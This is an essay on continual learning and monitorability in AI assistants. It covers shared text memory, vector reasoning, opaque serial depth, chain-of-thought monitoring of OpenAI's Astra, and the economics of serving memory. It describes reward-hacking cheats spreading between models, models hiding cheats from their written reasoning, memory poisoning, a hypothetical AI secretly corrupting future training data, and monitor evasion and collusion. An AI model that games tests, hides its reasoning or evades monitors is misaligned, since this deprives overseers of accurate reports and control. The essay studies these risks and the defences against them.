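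Researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their highest goals. One view is that an agent benefits from asking how to do a job but not from asking whether the job is worth doing, and that developers can build agents that don't question their instructions. The essay replies that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so agents will have the habit of questioning goals, though it concedes that they may not apply it to their highest goals.

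The paper lists several things that could lead an agent to reflect on its values. Its goals may conflict, or it may face a situation in which people have no settled preferences. A change in its picture of the world could also unsettle its values. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity is nothing beyond psychological continuity, and inferred that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. Finally, developers may ask for reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it hopes Claude will have, Anthropic says it wants Claude to examine those values and find that it endorses them.

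The last of these is the most persuasive because it is already happening. It doesn't show that an agent would keep revising its goals while it works, and good character training might survive reflection. The rest of the case relies heavily on analogies with human philosophers. If the worry is correct, storing memory as text helps, because a monitor can look for notes about goals. But the assistant's new principle about honesty would be harder to catch than a declaration of new values, because it reads like ordinary advice on writing release notes.

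### Spread between instances

Instances of an assistant often share one set of notes, so a conclusion reached by one can influence the rest. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that misaligned values could spread this way. Most values give an agent no particular reason to influence later instances, but a desire for long-term influence does, so that desire is especially likely to end up in shared memory. It could be too rare at release for any test to find and become common later.

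In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI welfare. It usually does little about it, but occasionally it leaves a prominent note for later instances in a memory that people can't read. Over many rounds, the concern becomes strong enough to motivate the AI to secretly corrupt the training data of future models. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear case of it.

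A commenter on Mallen's essay expects selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter argues that if training hasn't produced a model that seeks power, shared notes probably won't either, unless the developer worked hard to prevent power-seeking in training and ignored it afterwards. On this view, bad habits already seen in training are the most likely to spread in the near term.

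That fits the best experimental evidence. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) started with small open models that had learned in training to pass automatic tests without solving the programming problem. They paired a source model of this kind with a target model that hadn't had that training. In each of 12 rounds, the two models separately attempted the same new task, and a program saved their code and test results in a memory that the target could consult. The table shows the percentage of the target's submissions that were confirmed cheats.

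| Target | Source: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Source: Gemma-3-12B | Source: Gemini 3.1 Pro, after a chain begun by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.7 | 13.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 19.7 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 0.3 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The last column comes from a chain of handovers on hard problems. Each agent read passing solutions from the previous agent, and the original cheat was involved only in the first handover. Agents later in the chain wrote more frequent and more persuasive comments justifying the cheat. By the sixth handover, the code was more persuasive to other models than the original.

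Hu and colleagues also worked out when a cheat spreads. Let x be the small share of cheats among the passing solutions, and let each new agent read k of them. About kx of its attempts will include one cheat among the examples. If the agent copies it with probability θ₁, and passes without cheating with probability u₀ when it sees no cheats, the share at the next step is roughly Rx, where

R = kθ₁ / u₀

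With five examples and a 5 per cent chance of copying, R is 0.5 if the agent can solve half of the problems honestly, so the cheat dies out, but 1.25 if it can solve only a fifth of them, so the cheat spreads. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimate of R was 3.40 (95 per cent interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the copied code included a justification and below 1 when it didn't.

The formula suggests that diluting the memory with sound solutions would help. When Hu and colleagues drew just over half of the candidate solutions from a stock known to be correct, the cheat became less common. The codebase assistant's owners could likewise add solutions that engineers have checked to its shared memory, especially for the hardest jobs.

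These results show that shared text can transmit bad behavior from a weak model to a much stronger one. They don't show the process Mallen fears, because the target models copied something that appeared to work, and nothing indicates that they were trying to influence later instances.

A character stored in files is also easy to copy. The notes that Claude Code loads take up at most 25KB, while even a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16GB at two bytes per weight. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a scenario by the writer Egg Syntax in which agents copy the files that define their personality and start new agents with them, without having to steal any weights. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that already do something similar with human help, by persuading users to post "seed prompts" online so that other people can start the same persona. A copied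 character still needs a capable model to run on, and a different model may respond differently to the same files. The essay presents easy copying as a real disadvantage of text, but a smaller concern than values spreading through a shared memory that nobody can read.

### Misconduct and attacks through context

Emergent misalignment can arise from context alone, without fine-tuning. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight pieces of bad financial or sporting advice and then asked 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the advice as examples of an assistant's answers, the rate of misaligned replies was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 for sport than when it received the same text as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1 per cent. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions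 unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime.

Misalignment depended on whether the model treated the text as behaviour to continue. When the prompt contained a log of an assistant's bad financial answers, the model gave misaligned replies 3.9 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised this to 52.3 per cent. With documents instead of the log, the same instruction raised the rate from 0 to 68.0 per cent.

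A coding assistant's memory can easily resemble that second prompt, because it records what earlier instances did and a team may reasonably tell a new instance to follow those records. The danger is smaller than these figures suggest, since real notes are mostly sound and several other leading models showed no gap. But a company can't assume a memory is harmless just because it was harmless with another model or under a different heading in the prompt.

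An outsider may also plant a memory, which is called memory poisoning. The attacker gets the assistant to read a misleading text and save it as a lesson, which then affects sessions that have no contact with the attacker. Hu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dong and others on attackers who do this using only ordinary queries. The attacker doesn't need to change the weights, and testing the released model with an empty memory wouldn't reveal the problem.

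Labelling where each memory came from should help. When Liu and colleagues used a system message to mark the supplied text as untrusted evidence, a human reviewer found no misaligned replies among the sampled outputs. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the label. A label also gives no protection if the assistant later rewrites the memory and leaves out the source.

### What the files leave out

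People can learn from a memory store only what is in it. Ben Rank and Maksym Andriushchenko argue that memory faithfulness will become its own research subject. An agent's memories are faithful if they match what it did and what now drives its behaviour.

Text written after release won't describe habits the model already had. In an early version of the word-chain setting, Biddulph and Carroll found that the model often left out the self-criticism even before any optimisation, so the optimised prompt didn't need an instruction to do so. An engineer who read all of the codebase assistant's notes would learn nothing about a tendency in its original weights.

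Models also leave things out of accounts of their own work. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, trained models wrote a short block of reasoning with each solution. The two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30 per cent of their cheats in this text, and the Llama and Gemma models hid nearly all of theirs, although no reward encouraged concealment. The text explained single answers and was not a long-term memory, but an agent that omits a shortcut from its explanation may well omit it from its notes. Even a true entry can mislead, as when the shared memory correctly recorded that the cheating code had passed its tests.

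Some of an agent's memory is stored outside its memory folder. Mallen counts codebases and workplace chat as long-term memory because later instances read them. A comment in billing code that justifies a shortcut will remain after someone deletes every note in the folder.

Written memory also takes a long time to review. At HunterJay's rate of 10,000 tokens a day, one assistant writes 1.8 million tokens in six months, or around 1.35 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 90 hours, and a company with 200 assistants would need about 18,000 hours. HunterJay's proposed length penalty would reduce the total, but might make the notes harder to read.

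A company could have a model read the AI's written memory. Mallen suggests periodically asking the AI whether its memory shows signs of misaligned values spreading, but warns that an instance persuaded by what it reads may not report it. A copy with no access to the memory can't be persuaded by it, but may fail to recognise a bad action if understanding it requires knowledge of months of earlier work. Keeping several separate memories, or deleting them from time to time, limits how far any one idea can spread, but also loses useful lessons.

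Evaluators can't easily reproduce such a memory store before release. They could generate a synthetic one of the same size, but in a real store each entry depends on earlier ones, and which entries survive depends on months of work. Because the memory is text, though, the company can fairly easily copy the assistant's actual files every few weeks and run the original safety tests twice, once with the files loaded and once without. The weights are the same in both runs, so any difference beyond chance comes from the memory, and the company can remove groups of notes to find the ones responsible. The tests would still miss a note that matters only in situations they don't cover.

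## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A company can keep its assistant's weights fixed and still be unable to read what the assistant has learned. People can follow that learning only if the model saves its lessons as text and reasons in words when it uses them. A developer could train a model to do either in vectors instead, then freeze the weights and release it. Latent reasoning, which some researchers call neuralese, could make learning from context more powerful, but people could no longer follow it by reading.

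### What one step passes to the next

A transformer produces each token by passing vectors through its layers, then feeds that token back into the first layer as the newest input. Attention lets the model use vectors from earlier tokens when it processes later ones, but Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that only a written token can carry a result from the later layers back to the earlier ones.

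A token can hold far less information than a hidden vector. One of the models tested has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token holds at most log₂ 151,936, or about 17 bits. Each of the same model's hidden vectors has 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much. A model couldn't use all of that capacity, but even 1 per cent of it would equal about 19 tokens.

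Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, passes the vector on directly. Let hₜ be the model's final hidden vector at step t, and let xₜ₊₁ be the input to the next step. Ordinarily, the model uses hₜ to choose a token vₜ and looks up that token's vector in a table E:

xₜ₊₁ = E(vₜ)

In Coconut's latent steps, the model skips the token:

xₜ₊₁ = hₜ

Suppose an engineer asks the codebase assistant why the billing tests failed. The assistant reads the question as text, then feeds its final vector back in as the next input, perhaps ten times, before writing its answer in words. A vector can represent two possible causes at once, while a written step has to name one of them first. The engineer sees the answer but not the steps that led to it.

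### Results from 2025 and 2026

The larger recent experiments mostly use looped transformers, which pass each token's vectors through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Looping adds hidden computation within a token but, unlike Coconut, doesn't replace the written tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes most of the designs in the table.

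| Model or study | Parameters | Design | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | Loops 4 blocks, up to 64 times | Common-sense scores level off after about 8 loops, while mathematics and coding gain from more |
| Ouro-Thinking | 2.6 billion | Loops 48 blocks 4 times | Computes 192 blocks while storing weights for 48 |
| Nanbeige4.2 (July 2026) | 3 billion | Loops 22 blocks twice | A third pass adds little and makes training slower and less stable |
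| Full-bandwidth transformer (August 2026) | 1 billion | Mixes the last token's final vector into the next input | Shorter reasoning on the MATH500 test with equal or better accuracy, but no shortening after instruction tuning |
| SMELT (September 2026) | Up to 54 billion | Runs the middle half of the blocks twice | Same quality for an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation |

These gains are real but modest. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, cites studies in which looped models match ordinary ones while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. SMELT's estimate is probably a better guide, because it compares models with about the same total parameters, computation per token and memory for the KV cache. Looping mainly saves space for weights, because a model that runs 22 blocks twice needs about as much computation per token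 as one with 44 separate blocks.

### Why it could help a model learn from context

*Beyond Parameters*, a June 2025 study that Raschka describes, found that looping hardly changed how many facts a model could store but improved its multi-step mathematics. That kind of improvement could help an assistant with fixed weights, because its notes already supply the facts but it has trouble combining them.

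Vectors could also store more detailed memories than text. A written summary may keep a procedure but drop the locations of the objects it applies to, whereas a vector summary of the same length has room for both. In a reply to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a commenter predicts that continual learning will push developers towards vector memories, which would act like a KV cache that the model keeps recomputing as it works. The commenter expects that agents that learn this way could invent their own concepts and languages, and that translating their words would then not be enough to understand them. Nobody has shown a large model learning a job better from vector memories than from good notes.

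Training is the main obstacle. With ordinary text, every token in a training example is known in advance, so a computer can process all the positions in parallel. In Coconut, each input is the previous step's output, so the steps have to run in order. Looping has a milder version of this problem. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) notes that Huginn's many loops made it significantly slower to train than a fixed-depth model with as many parameters, and looks for ways to train such models with less computing. The essay on Astra suggests that recurrent designs become more practical as developers use a larger share of their computing for reinforcement learning. That would make sense, since in reinforcement learning a model already has to generate its attempts one token at a time.

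Developers also benefit from being able to read a model's reasoning. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn. Readable reasoning can also help sell a product, because customers want to know why an agent did something. But OpenAI has hidden most of its models' raw reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1, and Kahn notes that obscured reasoning is harder for competitors to copy. So debugging is probably a stronger reason than sales to keep reasoning in words.

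### Vectors and private shorthand

If the assistant reasons in vectors but saves its notes as text, an engineer can read the rule about the local database but can't see how the assistant decided to apply it. The engineer can follow each decision if the assistant reasons in words, but can't list what it remembers if its memory is stored as vectors.

Text can also become hard to read. Training that rewards short reasoning or notes, as HunterJay's length penalty would, may compress them into a private shorthand. A line such as "bill: db 1st, inv no split, sec ok urg" might mean that the next instance should start with the database, keep the invoicing module whole, and skip security review on urgent fixes. An engineer could guess the instruction about the database and miss the one about security review.

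Released models have begun to use this kind of shorthand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. AISI's testers could generally follow it, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning, and some would probably make sense only with extra context. The testers also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read later in long tasks. With shorthand, a person can at least see that it is getting harder to read and ask the model to expand it.

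Stored vectors also vary in how easily people can check them. If a program saves the KV cache for the architecture manual, people can check the manual, but they soon have no document to check against if the assistant keeps rewriting its vectors as it works. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a memory made of such vectors makes it harder to use one model to monitor another. A monitor that shares the memory could use it to collude with the agent, and a monitor without it knows less than the agent does.

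### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose opaque serial depth as a measure of how much reasoning a design can hide. It is the largest number of simple operations that a system can perform one after another without a readable step in between. Operations that run in parallel don't add to it.

For example, a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9 steps. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps. The second takes 4, because it multiplies again (1 step), adds four numbers in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). The output layer only multiplies and adds, which takes 3.

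For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the upper bound with T tokens in context is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

For an input of about 131,000 tokens, the longest the model accepts, the bound is 11,662. A chain of thought doesn't raise the bound, however long it is, because each written token is a point where the reasoning can be read. If the same model took 100 Coconut steps before writing anything, the bound would be about 1.17 million.

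In the next table, L is the number of layers, D the size of the vectors, T the number of tokens and C the number of latent steps. The formulas show only how depth grows.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries hidden vectors from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Coconut | L × C × (log T + log D) |
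| Vector memory that the model reads and rewrites | No limit in terms of L, D and T |

The measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts and vectors, and at up to roughly 48 times if they can't. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the larger figure to about a third.

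Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes a stricter rule. A step counts as readable only if the model first learned at that step to imitate text or other human media, still produces only tokens whose meanings come from that training, and has not been altered to use those tokens as a code for something else. This excludes Coconut, and also "abstract" chains of thought, whose tokens are separate symbols that correspond to no human word. A 2026 paper with the same title discusses a looser rule that would accept any step that outputs only a few bits, including steps that output such symbols. Neither rule detects private shorthand. Redwood Research deliberately counts a step as "readable" after ordinary training, even if the text becomes illegible in practice.

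By the stricter measure, a standard transformer's depth is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens of context has a depth of about 4,920. Running its layers twice gives 9,840, the same as a model with 120 layers. Redwood Research found no open-source model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Developers can calculate a model's depth before training it, so they can use it to decide what to build.

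Safety researchers disagree about how low the figure has to be. Fabien Roger counts a model as relying mainly on text if it never goes through more than 100,000 operations without producing a word. By his count, a pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times between words and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving thinks this limit is far too high. After asking specialists in circuit complexity, he concluded that a limit on depth provides little assurance unless it is very low.

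### Why silent memory removes the limit

If the codebase assistant saves its lessons as text, its reasoning passes through readable text with every note, so six months of notes don't increase its opaque serial depth. Redwood Research says the same of written summaries and of agents that send each other text.

Now suppose the assistant has a vector memory that it can read and rewrite without producing a token. On Monday it works on a problem and saves the result as vectors. On Tuesday it continues from those vectors and saves new ones. If each session adds d steps to the chain, n sessions produce a hidden chain of

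n × d

If the assistant did 10 tasks a day for 50 days, with 11,662 steps per task, the chain would be about 5.8 million steps long. Writing thousands of words in that time wouldn't shorten the chain, because the longest path runs through the memory rather than the words.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the depth unbounded because nothing in the model itself limits n. They expect that any limit a developer put on the number of times the assistant writes to its memory would be too high to reassure anyone. A developer might do better to make the assistant restate its memory in words every night and rebuild the vectors from that text alone. The chain would then start again each morning, but the assistant would lose whatever it failed to write down, which vector memory was supposed to prevent.

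### How well people can monitor written reasoning

Opaque serial depth matters only if written reasoning is informative. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from several AI laboratories argued that it is, because a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and a monitor can check that text for signs of misconduct. They also called this opportunity fragile. Several OpenAI researchers were among the co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

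A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Models sometimes follow a hint without mentioning it, so their chains of thought are not fully faithful. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies (Emmons et al. and Deng et al.) in which models did badly at evading a monitor on tasks they could complete only by reasoning in words. Monitoring therefore gives more protection on difficult tasks than on tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

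Astra can do much more reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing it out. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. AISI estimated that, when answering immediately, Astra solves half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

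OpenAI also had a second model monitor Astra by reading its reasoning and answering questions about it, such as whether a hint had affected Astra's answer. The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, or almost nothing, and it narrowed when the chains were longer. Longer chains didn't help in one set of health questions, where the hint changed Astra's answers but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

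Astra can also follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In tests with chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with this skill can more easily write reasoning that looks innocent. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it succeeded more often than Sol, but it apparently couldn't hide reasoning that a task required.

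These tests show what Astra can do under pressure more than what it tends to do. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that monitors reading only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. The company still calls the decline serious, and says that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident that it could detect misconduct.

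### Does Astra reason in vectors?

As of September 2026, no deployed frontier model was publicly known to replace its written reasoning with vectors. Astra is the closest case. According to Kahn, *The Information* reported that part of Astra is a looped transformer, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra probably loops, but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, with more hidden computation before each token, and Astra does. Kahn's article is therefore misleading when it says that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer.

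Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. The system card attributes none of the change in controllability to architecture and notes that the change grew during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research is less sure and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of the overall decline.

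A rough calculation suggests that a factor of two could matter. The essay on Astra cites experiments with open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of problem that a model could solve without writing. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the length by about

2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

AISI's two estimates differ by a factor of 8.6. But according to the essay, the precise figure of 1.3 is unreliable, and loops are likely to help less than separate layers. Sol's depth is also unknown, so Astra may not be twice as deep as its predecessor. The calculation shows only that Pachocki's statement doesn't rule out architecture as a cause.

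Ryan Greenblatt worries that the number of loops may be an adjustable setting, which OpenAI has kept low and could easily raise. Whoever runs Huginn, for example, can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. But Nanbeige's developers found little benefit beyond two, so it isn't clear that a frontier model would gain much from dozens. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more troubled by the precedent Astra sets than by Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications.

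### Can people decode the vectors?

Vectors might turn out to be readable. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes a vector from inside a model and shows which words the model would produce if it stopped there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that Coconut's vectors may be understandable in this way, and count them as opaque only for the calculation. More recent methods train a model to describe another model's vectors in sentences.

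The evidence so far comes mostly from models that learned to reason in words. These models turn their vectors into words at every step, so it isn't surprising that a decoder finds words in the vectors. If a model were trained to pass vectors to itself for months, nothing comparable would keep those vectors close to language. A commenter on the essay about Astra answered the prediction about private languages by citing a December 2025 paper on decoding encoded reasoning, but added that nobody seemed to have tried this on encodings that a model develops during reinforcement learning.

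Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking questions about the model's reasoning that have known answers and testing whether the vectors alone are enough to answer them. Engineers could teach the codebase assistant 100 facts, let it rewrite its vector memory for a month, and measure how many facts a decoder recovers. They should also search for questions that the decoder gets wrong. If nobody thinks to ask about security review, a decoder that recovers "start the database first" may still miss a change in the assistant's criteria for when a review is necessary.

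Monitoring text isn't guaranteed to work either, since a model could in principle hide undetectable messages in ordinary sentences. But a model starts with a strong tendency to use words as people do, and training has to work against that tendency.

### Hidden reasoning compared with hidden learning

Weight updates and latent reasoning remove different kinds of evidence. Suppose the assistant learns to skip security review on urgent fixes. If it learned this through fine-tuning and reasons in words, there is no written rule to find, but a monitor might catch it writing "this is urgent, so I'll skip the review". If the rule is in a text file and the assistant reasons in vectors, an engineer can find and delete the rule but can't see how the assistant interprets the word "urgent".

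| Design | Can people read what it learned? | Can people read how it reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Text notes, written reasoning | Yes | Mostly |
| Text notes, vector reasoning | Yes | No |
| Weight updates, written reasoning | No | Mostly |
| Rewritten vector memory, vector reasoning | No | No |

Written reasoning only partly makes up for unreadable weights. A model may need no reasoning to follow a well-practised habit, and Astra's results suggest that models can do more and more without it.

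Latent reasoning also has an advantage over continual weight updates. Looping is built into a model before evaluators test it, so their results still apply to the weights that customers use.

A vector memory that the assistant silently rewrites hides both the lessons it stores and the reasoning that produced them, and it keeps changing after release. The company can still delete the vectors to return to the tested model, but without a reliable decoder, it has only the assistant's behaviour to help it judge when to do so.

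## Cost, current products and forecasts

A company may want an assistant whose lessons and reasoning its engineers can read, but vendors decide what to offer, and they must pay for the computers that run it. A vendor normally serves many customers from one set of weights. Its GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, process requests in batches, which makes each request much cheaper. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that giving each user different weights would prevent this sharing unless engineers found new ways to batch requests. The added cost depends heavily on how much of the model differs between users, so the problem is worse for Hope, where almost all the parameters can change during a session, than for Titans, which changes only its memory network.

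### Serving one customer's lessons

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory. If 40 customers are each waiting for a token, it can read the weights once and use them for all 40. It also has to read each customer's KV cache, which it can share only between requests that begin with the same text.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, makes a convenient example. It has 32 layers. For each token, every layer stores a key and a value for each of 8 attention heads, with 128 numbers in each. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

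2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

or about 131 kB. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 adds 16 numbers for every input and every output of each matrix it modifies. The inputs and outputs of the seven main matrices in a layer add up to 81,920, so an adapter for all of them takes up

16 × 81,920 × 32 × 2 = 83,886,080 bytes

or about 84 MB.

| What the vendor keeps for one customer | Size | Number of cached tokens that would take up the same space |
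|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens of notes, as text on a disk | About 2 MB | 15 |
| Rank-16 adapter | 84 MB | 640 |
| KV cache for 6,000 tokens of notes | 0.79 GB | 6,000 |
| Full copy of the weights | 16 GB | About 122,500 |
| KV cache for 500,000 tokens of notes | 65.5 GB | 500,000 |

HunterJay's assistant would have 500,000 tokens of notes after 50 days, more than fit in Llama 3.1 8B's context window of about 128,000 tokens. The 6,000 tokens are roughly the most that Claude Code loads from its own notes.

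Text is by far the cheapest thing to store, but it becomes expensive when a model reads it. An adapter takes up no more GPU memory than a page or two of notes. It also doesn't prevent batching, because a server can keep the main weights shared. For a customer with adapter matrices A and B, each modified layer computes

y = Wx + B(Ax)

In multi-adapter serving, the GPU reads W once and applies it to the whole batch, then applies each customer's A and B only to that customer's request.

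Suppose a GPU has 80 GB of memory and can read 3,000 GB per second. Reading the shared weights for one step takes about 5 milliseconds, however many customers are in the batch. Giving 40 customers an adapter each raises this to 6.5 milliseconds, and giving them 6,000 tokens of notes each raises it to 16. Forty full copies of the weights would take 214 milliseconds of GPU time per step and would need at least ten GPUs, since only four copies fit on each. (These figures leave out the text of the current task, which adds the same amount in every case.)

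So the batching objection is strong against private copies of a whole model but weak against adapters. Even private copies aren't wasteful for every customer. A bank with thousands of employees could fill batches with its own requests. A firm with two programmers would leave an expensive machine mostly idle. The exact ratios will differ for leading models, which are much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, and for some newer designs, which store less per token.

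### Paying for notes

Vendors can reduce the cost of notes with prompt caching, in which the server saves the KV cache for the start of a prompt and reuses it for the next request. Caching matters a great deal for agents, which may call the model hundreds of times in one task. According to Zvi's newsletter, Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, $2.50 per million to write them to a cache and $0.20 per million to read them back.

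At those prices, if an assistant calls the model 200 times per task with 6,000 tokens of notes, the notes cost $2.40 per task without a cache and about $0.25 with one. With 500,000 tokens of notes, they cost $200 without a cache and $21.15 with one. At 10 tasks a day over 250 working days, rereading the longer notes with the cache would cost about $53,000 a year. A company might accept this for an assistant that did the work of a senior engineer, who costs more than $200,000 a year according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, but it wouldn't for a phone service.

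Caching works best when the notes don't change, but a system that learns through its notes has to keep updating them. Each token's key and value depend on the tokens before it, so if the assistant edits a line near the top of its notes, the server has to reprocess everything from that line onward. The assistant can avoid most of this reprocessing by putting stable rules first and adding new lessons at the end. Caching also doesn't reduce the space that notes take up in the context window.

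Retrieval saves more. If a search picks out 5,000 relevant tokens from the 500,000, the KV cache for the notes shrinks from 65.5 GB to 0.66 GB. But the assistant then depends on the search, and it may not look up the lesson about the database until the billing tests have failed.

Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so three training passes over the notes would take about as much as reading them nine times. If an assistant would otherwise reread the notes every morning without a cache, training would make up for that computation in under two weeks. But a model often needs many rephrasings of a fact to learn it properly, and somebody has to test the result. Weight updates therefore make the most economic sense for lessons that apply to many requests and rarely change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly predicts that the first applications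 will be those where a developer can compute an update once and share it among many users.

### Whose lessons end up where

Sharing an update is cheap because everyone gets the same weights, but this also creates a privacy problem. Suppose two competing payment companies use the same coding assistant. If the vendor trains the shared weights on both companies' sessions, the assistant might suggest one company's fraud check to the other. A filter could remove names and passwords from the training data, but removing the secret fraud check would also remove the useful lesson.

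In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay imagines a system that keeps new information in a short-term buffer and trains only the relevant lessons into the weights every hour, which keeps private information out of the weights. The hard part is then building the program that decides which lessons are relevant. Keeping separate notes or adapters for each customer is simpler and safer, as long as the server loads the right ones.

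The same problem arises within a company. Engineers shouldn't see what the assistant learned while helping another department with redundancies. If the lessons are in text files, the company can set permissions for each file. If the company trained one adapter on both departments' work, it can't switch off half of the adapter for engineers, so it would need a separate adapter for each level of access.

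Deletion requests are also easier to meet when the information is stored as text. If a former employee asks the company to delete personal information, the company can search the files, remove the relevant lines and discard any caches made from them. It should also look for summaries that repeat the information. If the information was trained into an adapter, the reliable method is to discard the adapter and train another on the remaining records. That works only if the company has kept those records, which may mean storing raw sessions much longer than it otherwise would.

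To remove information from shared weights, the vendor would have to return to a checkpoint from before the information entered training and repeat every later update. At one update every five hours, as in Cursor's loop, that would be about 430 updates after three months. Training the model not to mention the information would be quicker but might leave it in the weights.

Upgrades also favour text, since a new model can read the old notes but somebody has to retrain private weights for it. That retraining would be frequent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Zvi mentions in *AI #196* that Astra 6.2 was out by November 26, twelve weeks later. A company that spent the first month after the release collecting data for an adapter would have had at most two months to use the adapter before a newer version arrived.

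A company that saved its logs could automate the retraining. But the logs would record the old model's attempts, so they would be off-policy data for the new model, and training on such data tends to increase forgetting. The company could instead give its notes to a copy of the new model and use self-distillation to train their content into an adapter. The notes would then be the permanent record, and the company would rebuild the adapter whenever it changed models.

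Companies don't always want the newest version, either. In *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A customer can switch models freely if its lessons are in text files, but would lose them if they are in an adapter for one vendor's model. This gives vendors a commercial reason to offer adapters and customers a reason to be wary of them.

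### Products in late 2026

The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude work through the context and don't change the model's weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes them as summarising conversations into a profile of the user, which the program puts in the context window at the start of each new conversation. Transformer adds that Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it when necessary.

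A consumer product has so many users that its vendor will almost inevitably store what it learns about each one in notes rather than in weights. Storing 25KB of notes for each of a billion users would take 25 terabytes. Storing a rank-16 adapter for each would take 84 petabytes, over 3,000 times as much, even for a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B, and the vendor would also have to train and test a billion adapters.

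Companies are promising longer memory in newer consumer products. Meta released the model Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said it can carry information across "days, weeks, months", according to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). Meta plans to use it in the paid version of its personal agent. OpenAI has introduced Dots, an always-on agent based on Astra that comes with its Pro subscription. Long memory and constant operation are not evidence of weight updates, since saved notes can support both. Meta is also trying to reduce the cost of running Muse Wonder for billions of people, so it is unlikely to give each of them private weights.

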